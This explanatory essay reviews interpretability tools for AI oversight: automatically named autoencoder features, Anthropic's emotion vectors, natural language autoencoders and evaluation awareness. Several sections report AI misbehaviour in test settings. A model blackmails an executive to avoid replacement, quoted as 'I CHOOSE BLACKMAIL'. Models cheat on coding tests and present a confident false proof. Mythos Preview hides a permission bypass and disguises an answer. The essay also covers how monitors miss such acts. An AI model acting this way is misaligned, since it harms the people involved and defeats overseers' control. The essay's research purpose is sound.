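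The first part of the formula penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. The result describes each activation in terms of a few active features, fewer than 60 at a time in some sets. The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so training keeps whatever directions rebuild activations accurately with few active features, whether or not people have a word for them.

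### How a feature gets its name

Since an autoencoder can have millions of features, researchers usually have a language model name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of text through two open models and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 short excerpts with the activating words marked and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. One feature responded to "return", "retreat" and "regression", and the language model described the pattern as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Naming a million features this way would cost about $200.

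A language model then tests the name by using it to predict which new excerpts activate the feature. Scores from one version of this test correlated fairly well with human ratings of the names (0.69), and the names scored about as well as names written by a person. But the test only checks whether a name predicts when the feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output.

### Misses and false alarms

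Paulo and colleagues found that names based on the excerpts where a feature was most active were precise but did worse on excerpts where it was weakly active. Names based on excerpts of all strengths covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. A researcher who both writes and tests a name on the strongest excerpts will not notice that it fits weak activations less well, but an operator will see those too.

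A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its name. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's own examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of the 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of how well a description predicts their activity, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples, so the failures were not due to poor imitation.

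About 94% of these features therefore responded to more than half of the texts. But before testing, Tian and colleagues had excluded almost 80% of their original 10,000 features because they were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that larger autoencoders had more misses on average.

Tian and colleagues call this measure the feature's sensitivity, but in signal detection terms it is a hit rate. It limits the share of cases an operator can catch by relying on the feature. If a feature labeled "harmful requests" is active on half of all harmful requests, an operator who intervenes only when it is active will miss at least half of them.

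False alarms are a particular risk for mental labels, because mental activities tend to come with characteristic words. When a model works through a problem, its text is full of "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that merely detects "wait" will look like a reasoning feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, as earlier researchers had done to identify "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active.

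For the remaining features, Ma and colleagues used a language model to search for counterexamples. The model produced text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No feature passed all the tests.

They also offer a mathematical explanation of why autoencoders might prefer the word to the activity. Suppose an activation contains a cue word of size 1, along with reasoning of the same total size spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. The penalty on feature strengths subtracts λ/2 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue survives at 0.7, while almost all of the reasoning disappears. In general, if the spread-out part has total size b and covers m directions, the share of its squared size that survives is on average at most

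√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

In the example, u is 3, so at most 0.3% remains. Real autoencoders are messier than this idealised one, and a model could still represent reasoning through many features together. The result counts against labelling any single feature "reasoning", as a screen with one line per feature would require.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secret Agenda* that features automatically labelled as deception mostly stayed inactive while a model lied.

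### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A name based on the text that activates a feature describes what kind of text the model is processing, but operators usually want to know what the model will do next. Researchers can investigate this by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used steering to test feature names based on the text that activates each feature. They asked a language model to match a feature's name to one of three sets of text, one written while they strengthened that feature and two written while they strengthened others. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2, the language model chose correctly about 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Names based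 on the words that a feature makes more likely did better on this test but were generally worse at predicting what activates the feature. Names that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, although the researchers warn that the output test is noisy.

One feature responds mainly to text about business competition and pushes the model towards words about war. The combination produces phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which no one would expect from either description alone. The researchers also compared the two kinds of name by hand for 100 features, using only names that had passed both tests. The names were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one name was more general than the other, or the two described different aspects of the feature.

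### The coffee feature and the coffins

Ronge and colleagues examined individual features closely, first reproducing a successful result. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to it. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Several labels for more abstract concepts, including one for regret, mourning and sadness, also matched how their features behaved.

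Other labels did not.

| Automatic label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | "coffee", but also "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | "Morocco", but also "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | any "exposure", including a camera's |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | "cup of poison", but not "coffee" alone |
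| Discussions of climate change | over 96% of all tokens |

The feature also affects whether the model writes "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff". The label "references to coffee" was a reasonable guess, presumably because most words that start with those letters are about coffee.

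Even roughly correct labels did not distinguish features from one another. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, drinks or cafés. The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the café feature. The matching feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently.

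Steering was just as irregular. Mildly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength. Another coffee feature produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the model's grammar was breaking down.

These examples show that bad labels are easy to find, but they were selected from one small model, so they don't show how common bad labels are. Ronge and colleagues also could not always tell whether the feature, the label or the steering was at fault. None of the labels in the table is a mental term, so a ban on mental vocabulary would not have prevented any of these errors. But such errors may be harder to notice when the label is a mental term. It is obvious that a coffin is not a kind of coffee, but much less obvious what an "afraid" feature should and should not respond to.

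Companies still have a reason to want readable labels. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a monitor for AI agents that they developed at Barclays. It reads a model's features just before each action, estimates whether the agent needs an outside tool and how risky the action is, and could then allow the action, send it for review or block it. A simpler classifier that reads the raw activations predicts better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can trace an alarm to a named feature. Giving up some predictive accuracy for this is worthwhile only if the names are accurate. Otherwise, the auditor may get a false explanation for a correct alarm and look for the problem in the wrong place.

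### How Anthropic made the emotion vectors

The 171 emotion words that Sofroniew and colleagues used ranged from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all, in which a character feels that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average for its own stories minus the average across all the emotions:

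v(desperate) = average(desperate stories) − average(all emotions)

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as being short fiction. The researchers then removed patterns that account for much of the variation in emotionally neutral transcripts. Neither step can remove things that regularly accompany desperation in stories, such as debts and deadlines, and the researchers accept that some of these confounds probably remain.

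A reading measures how far an activation points along the vector. On a large collection of other documents, the strongest readings came from passages that matched the emotion. The vectors also affect output as expected. For example, the "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. This label therefore has support from both what activates the pattern and what the pattern does, unlike most automatic labels.

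### The drug-dose test and the 64 activities

An emotion vector might still only be detecting emotional words. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they took a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading increased and the "calm" reading fell. A detector of emotional words could not have produced this result.

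In another version, the user was cheerful, reported that the pain was gone and asked for help getting more. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg while the model was still processing the user's message. The user was not terrified, so the reading reflected how dangerous the situation was. An operator could easily misread it as a measure of the user's mood or the model's own.

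The researchers next tested whether the vectors were related to the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and the fraud scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

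A correlation could arise without the vectors influencing anything, so the researchers also steered. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, which applies the same method to an agent, writes the operation as a formula. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) adds the vector v, scaled to length 1, to each activation h:

new h = h + s‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and s is the steering strength. Sofroniew and colleagues instead scale their steering vectors by the average activation length across a large dataset. They steered with one emotion at a time while the model read half of the activities, and did not steer while it read the other half. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that was chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after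 gaining 212 points. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most with preference also shifted it most.

The basic method seems to work in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in all nine small models, steering moved the target emotion's reading in the expected direction. But steering at similar strengths raised the "desperate" reading by 32 in one model and by 5,767 in another, and much of the difference came from the geometry of the models' activations rather than the strength of the emotion pattern. An operator who supervises two models therefore cannot compare their raw readings, even if the labels are the same.

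### Blackmail and cheating under steering

Some of the steering results concern misconduct. In one set of test scenarios, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails it reads show that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the released model rarely does so.

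Steering the model towards "desperate" increased the blackmail rate, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reports that the rate reached 72% when the researchers steered the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered it in the opposite direction. Steering away from "calm" also produced the most extreme text, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

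Other emotions had effects their names would not suggest. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Someone counting only blackmail would have recorded an improvement. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. In this scenario, an operator who saw "nervous" fall would probably be wrongly reassured.

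The results were similar on coding tasks with impossible requirements, where the model cheated more when researchers increased the "desperate" vector and less when they increased "calm". When they reduced "calm", the model cheated and its text was obviously agitated, with outbursts like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebration when the tests passed. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but the text sometimes stayed composed.

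Those composed transcripts are the best laboratory evidence that a label on an internal signal could help an operator. But the "desperate" signal was high in them because the researchers had raised it. Researchers can use steering to learn what happens when the signal is present, but not how often it appears unprompted before a model cheats or how often it appears when the model behaves well. An operator needs both rates to know how far to trust an alarm.

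The "desperate" and "angry" vectors can be active when the model's behaviour is harmless. The "desperate" vector became active in a long coding session when Claude was using up its token budget. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* recounts that the model decided to be efficient and continued with the remaining tasks, which is what a supervisor would want. The "angry" vector was active while the model recognised that a user was asking it to help exploit young, low-income customers. An operator who stopped the model because it was "angry" would have interrupted it as it was noticing the harm.

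### Whose desperation it is

The blackmail scenario also shows how "the model is desperate" can be a misreading. The "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading other people's emails, including one in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. It rose on the model's own reasoning later, when the model considered that "only 7 minutes remain" and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to sending routine emails. An operator who saw only the session's highest reading could not tell whether it reflected the executive's desperation or Alex's.

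The emotion vectors represent the emotions in the current text rather than those of any one party, so they temporarily track a character's emotions when Claude writes a story. Claude can still use its emotion representations from earlier in the conversation.

To separate the user's emotions from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote user messages that called for a reply in a different tone, such as a message from someone ignoring chest pains. Readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings just before the assistant's reply (a correlation of 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content better (0.87) than readings from the user's message did (0.59). An operator's screen could therefore reduce confusion between the two speakers' emotions by showing where in the conversation a reading comes from. The label "desperate, at the start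 of the assistant's reply" is more useful than "desperate" alone, though it still uses a mental term.

### An emotion or a situation

Even a measurement taken at the right place in a model may be mislabeled. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* points out that researchers have not found consistent brain signatures for particular human emotions, which vary between people and occasions. A fixed pattern for fear therefore looks more like a concept of fear than a state of being afraid. In an essay for The Transmitter, Nicole Rust is less concerned about the word "emotion" and compares it to "memory", which people use of laptops without supposing that a laptop experiences remembering. She still concludes that another word would probably avoid confusion, but that good alternatives are hard to find. The comparison may not work as well for "desperate", since computer users have had decades to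 get used to the technical sense of "memory".

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes an alternative that matters more for oversight, which is that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being observed. On Peiris's view, emotion vectors capture part of these representations because people describe such situations in emotional language. "Desperate" would then be an indirect name for "no acceptable way forward", a description much like the plainer label "active when a task keeps failing".

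Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. A model that has found a way forward would produce this sequence whether or not its method is legitimate. An operator who took "satisfied" as a sign that the proof was correct would have been wrong.

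In another set of tests, steering with positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while steering with negative ones made it pause and reason. A monitor that treats negative emotions as warnings would have flagged the pauses and missed the increased risk of destructive actions.

Peiris also argues that if desperation really drove the cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, strengthening it should have made the model sound desperate. This argument is less convincing, because a pattern could affect what a model does without affecting how it writes. Adding the vector did change how often the model cheated, and the dispute is about what in the vector caused this and therefore what to call it.

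Feature labels and emotion readings may differ in how well they reveal concealment. In two episodes in the same report, Mythos Preview hid what it had done, once by writing code that erased itself after getting around a restriction on its permissions, and once by widening a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic reported active autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion readings for these episodes. Peiris proposes measuring them. If the readings are flat, an operator who saw only emotion readings would have had no warning of either episode.

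## Laboratory tests of tools that turn activations into sentences

A feature label or an emotion reading gives an operator a word and a number. Some newer tools describe an activation in whole sentences, which are easier to read but contain more claims that could be wrong.

Anthropic describes an earlier kind, the activation oracle, as a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. In one demonstration, researchers used an oracle to extract a secret word from a model that had learned to give hints about the word but never state it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less success with the released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models. The oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and they confidently invented details when the testers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes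 came from paraphrasing text near the activation.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could guess a plausible reply from the question alone. Similarly, an operator who asks whether a model "knows it is being tested" may get an answer in mental terms only because the question used them.

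### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, needs no question. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both adapted from the model under study. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study processes a passage, and the researchers copy its activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
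2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of the activation, with h inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five snippets of text, z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the same layer, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between h and ĥ.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss:

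L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes a text more likely if it led to a small error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

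Training can't begin from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained on activations in place of words and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write short analyses of many text snippets. The verbalizer learned to produce each analysis from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This starting phase usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

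The objective rewards any text that the reconstructor can turn back into the right numbers, even if the text is false, unreadable or unrelated to what the activation represents. In some early runs without the starting phase, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The starting phase and a penalty for drifting from that phase's writing style keep the sentences readable, but neither checks whether they are accurate.

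The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code hidden in ordinary-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. They also showed that the text can identify something that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the verbalizer's text included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit words in that text with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

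### How often the sentences are true

The text about the carrot verse also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the conversation. Such confabulations are common. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller Claude model then split the resulting text into claims and checked each one against the document.

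| Kind of claim | Example | Share that the document supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The passage is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The passage mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The passage contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the document. For example, the verbalizer named a Korean chronicle when the passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the verbalizer's text for its themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and confirm findings by another method.

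This advice is sensible for claims about a document, but the researchers checked only those claims and say explicitly that their results do not cover claims about the model's own thinking. An operator can disprove the white jacket claim by searching the transcript, but can't disprove "the model suspects a test" that way. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that claims about internal reasoning could be wrong in the same way and are harder to verify. Recurrence is also weaker evidence for these claims, because a verbalizer that habitually describes a certain kind of text as suspicion will do so at every neighbouring token.

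The tools that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of each tool's claims. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the tool produced three different names, all wrong.

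The same texts were still informative. A language model that saw only the verbalizer's text correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the source's topic, tone or grammar. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A text full of false statements can therefore still inform a reader who takes the right things from it.

Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They reduced the problem by replacing the reconstruction score with one that reflects the whole range of activations a text could describe. For a version of Google's Gemma, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%.

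Some evidence suggests that the themes help in an investigation. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive, to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had an AI auditor try to find it. Anthropic reports that auditors with the new tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that had created the motive, while auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3%. Because the auditor was a language model, the experiment did not test whether the confabulations would mislead a person using the tool.

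### Starting from Carthage and from falsehoods

If the main training corrected errors, what the tool learned in the starting phase would matter little. Another group of researchers tested this by changing only the starting texts, using Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

In the first test, the researchers ended every starting text with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a phrase associated with the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence but stopped within 100 steps of the main training. The researchers then had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its analyses, which should have been harder to remove. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of the texts after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two texts in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, neither with affection, and one of them was about Carthage College.

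These results are reassuring. The verbalizer has limited space, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so training replaces it with something more useful.

In a second, less reassuring test, the researchers asked Claude to write starting texts in which every statement was related to the passage but false. They compared the tool that started from these texts with a control that started from ordinary texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage.

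| | Control | Started on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the starting phase | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the starting phase | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two tools reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made true claims about a tenth as often as the other. An operator who compared only their reconstruction scores would have had almost no reason to prefer the more truthful one. The main training also made the control less truthful.

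One likely reason is that a text can score well by getting a few things right. Even when asked for falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last words correctly, and a tool that learned only from the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements could also carry information if they vary with the passage in a regular way, since the reconstructor can learn the pattern.

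The researchers used one small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup. The percentages should not be applied to Claude, for which Anthropic's tool made many more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. This comparison is another example of better reconstruction not producing more true claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the scores more directly by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen tool with a false alternative. The reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of the claims. Dingeto calls this figure a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but the result suggests that the score mostly reflects the general subject of the text.

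*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare candidate descriptions with the true activation, which no operator could do. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not clearly better than chance. The reconstructor can be used to match a description to its conversation, but it is poor at checking whether a particular sentence in the description is true.

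### Where the mental words come from

The starting texts may have introduced some of the mental vocabulary. Claude wrote them under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each snippet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because Claude had to imagine a model's processing rather than write a plain summary. They add that it introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

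Other features of the starting texts clearly survive training. The researchers observed that the finished tools still write short paragraphs with topic headings. The instructions also required the last item to describe the very end of the snippet, and the tools still end their texts that way.

Some mental wording plausibly survives too, but no one has shown this. The only starting text the researchers published, about the Korean court, describes what the passage "requires" and does not attribute a thought or belief to anyone. Mental wording could also come from the verbalizer itself, which begins as a copy of a model that has already learned to describe itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the verbalizer has whatever vocabulary of self-description the original model gained from training.

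An experiment like the Carthage one could separate these explanations. Researchers would write two sets of starting texts with the same facts, one using words such as "thinks" and "suspects" and the other describing only the passage and its likely continuation. They would train a tool on each set and count the mental words in its output throughout training. If the difference between the tools lasted, the wording would come at least partly from the starting texts. If both tools ended up using mental words equally often, the wording would have to come from the copied model or the main training. Repeating the test with a model that had never had assistant training would help decide between those two.

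In the Carthage results, training removed wording that took up space without helping reconstruction, which suggests that mental words that survive training may be helping. They could help without being true. For example, if "suspects" appears mostly with artificial-looking prompts, it will help the reconstructor find the right activations whether or not the model suspects anything.

### A holder, an attitude and a content

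The one-word label "test" means only that a signal has something to do with tests. The sentence "The model suspects a test" makes three claims. The first is that the state belongs to the model, rather than to the user or a character in the text. The second is that the state is suspicion, rather than noticing a word, imagining a scene or predicting what comes next. The third is that the model suspects its present situation is a test.

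A sentence can be wrong about the content, the holder or the attitude while being right about the other two. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool got the content right 80% of the time, the holder right in 80% of those cases, and the attitude right in 80% of the cases where both were right. The whole sentence would then be true about 51% of the time. Whatever the actual figures, the whole sentence can never be right more often than its least reliable part. As with the emotion vectors, a reader can easily mistake the holder, and a sentence that begins with "the model" names a holder without showing that this is uncertain.

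Šekrst and Geld explain why a high reconstruction score doesn't show that a text's explanation of a state is true. In their example, a text says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, which may be enough for reconstruction. The score could therefore be just as high if the second claim, which explains what the state does, were missing or false. That explanation matters more to an operator because it suggests what the model will do next.

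The most thorough test of such a claim concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if the tool's text for any of them indicated awareness. They then varied conditions that should affect whether the model believes it is being tested. Flags were more common in tests than in ordinary use, increased or decreased when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and tended to decrease when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

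These results support the claim that something in the model responds to the difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass all of these checks, so none of them shows that the state is a belief. Summerfield and colleagues similarly object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation.

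Many of the flagged texts don't mention a belief. For example, "this is a safety evaluation context" and "Consistent with swebench task format" describe the kind of material the model is processing. The people who designed the measure attributed the belief to the model. Other texts do present the model as having a view, such as one from a blackmail test that reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An operator who sees only "the model believed it was being tested" cannot tell which kind of text that statement is based on.

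The measure gave false alarms on 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It identified the topic correctly, but a model can help someone design a test without believing it is in one. The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell near the remark. The researchers warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

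Testing whether a model believes something requires looking at its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They edited the text that the verbalizer had produced from the model's activations so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the change into a steering pattern, and applied it at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that steering would have the same effect if the text captured only a representation of the instructions. The model's choice of even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

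By Dennett's standard, "believes" and "suspects" should help an operator predict what a model will do when its situation changes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite an experiment in which several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They also tested whether an autoencoder could help show if a misleading hint had caused a small Qwen model's wrong answer. Its performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to it helped much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

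Šekrst and Geld propose identifying a state in one field and explaining it in another, and marking every explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the state. In this case, the first field might read "text resembles a safety evaluation" and the second "hypothesis: the model suspects a test". An operator could then act on the first without assuming the second is true.

Training for accuracy could make such a distinction more necessary. When Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims near the end of training, the text contained substantially fewer false claims about the source. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the text became vague. Their scoring instructions gave neither credit nor penalty for claims that the judge could not check, and listed "the model's inner state" as an example. An operator who notices that the tool no longer invents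 quotations may come to trust its statements about what the model believes, even though the new reward did not apply to those statements.

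## Experiments that change how an AI system is described

A label can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads too much into it. This problem arises in the reader, so tests on models cannot detect it. The most direct test is to give people different descriptions of the same AI system and compare their responses. Researchers have done this with product pitches, news articles, expert definitions and a story about an invented office assistant.

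In some experiments humanlike wording made almost no difference, while in others a new description greatly changed what people thought of a system or how closely they followed its advice. Much of this variation in results depends on whether the new wording restated the same facts or told people something different about the system.

### Humanlike and plain versions of the same text

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender tested a premise of their replacement vocabulary two years before they published it. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between fictitious products. There were 16 products in eight pairs, each pair of the same type, such as two drones or two personal assistants. Each product had a short pitch in two versions. The humanlike version used four or five phrases that treat the product as a thinker, an independent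 agent, a living thing or a speaker, and the plain version left those phrases out. A restaurant app, for example, "understands your dining preferences" in the humanlike version and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain one.

Every participant saw all eight pairs. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had the humanlike pitch and the other had the plain one. Some participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust as users, some chose the one they expected to give better output, and some answered both questions. On personal trust, they chose the product with the humanlike pitch in 51.0% of 4,985 choices. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so wording had at most a small effect on average. The figure for expected output was 50.9%, and people who knew more about computers answered much like everyone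 else.

Wording did seem to matter for a few products. In the first of two studies, participants chose the restaurant app over a stock-trading app 74% of the time when the restaurant app had the humanlike pitch and 58% when the stock-trading app had it. Two personal assistants showed a similar gap (61% against 50%), which remained in the second study after the researchers replaced words about thinking with words about acting (71% against 60%). For two military drones, the humanlike pitch made people less likely to choose a drone in the first study but made no difference in the second, where it used biological metaphors instead.

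However, some of the reported variation between products is an artefact. Inie and colleagues report that people preferred the plain pitch for Judy, a legal assistant for juries, but the humanlike pitch for its rival, JurisDecide. The wording cannot have caused this difference. Everyone saw one product with a humanlike pitch and the other with a plain one, so a preference for either style would affect both products equally. The apparent reversal comes from comparing raw counts between groups of different sizes, as 138 people saw the humanlike Judy beside the plain JurisDecide and 177 saw the opposite. In the first group, 57% of people chose JurisDecide, compared with 50% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

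Age was the only personal characteristic with a significant link to preference. People aged 61 to 65 preferred humanlike pitches and people over 65 preferred plain ones, but these groups had only 26 and 37 members. The researchers tested five characteristics against two kinds of trust, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The link with age, which reverses direction at 66, is probably a false positive.

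A choice between two products also shows only which one people prefer, not how much they trust either. Many participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured opinions directly, before and after people read seven or eight pages of published articles. Their 815 participants lived in the United States and had no background in computer science. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch.

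The researchers edited each packet of articles into two versions that gave the same information. For the plain version, they replaced verbs associated with people and rewrote sentences so that the AI system was a tool people used rather than the one acting. For example, the humanlike packet states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain packet states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers included only participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

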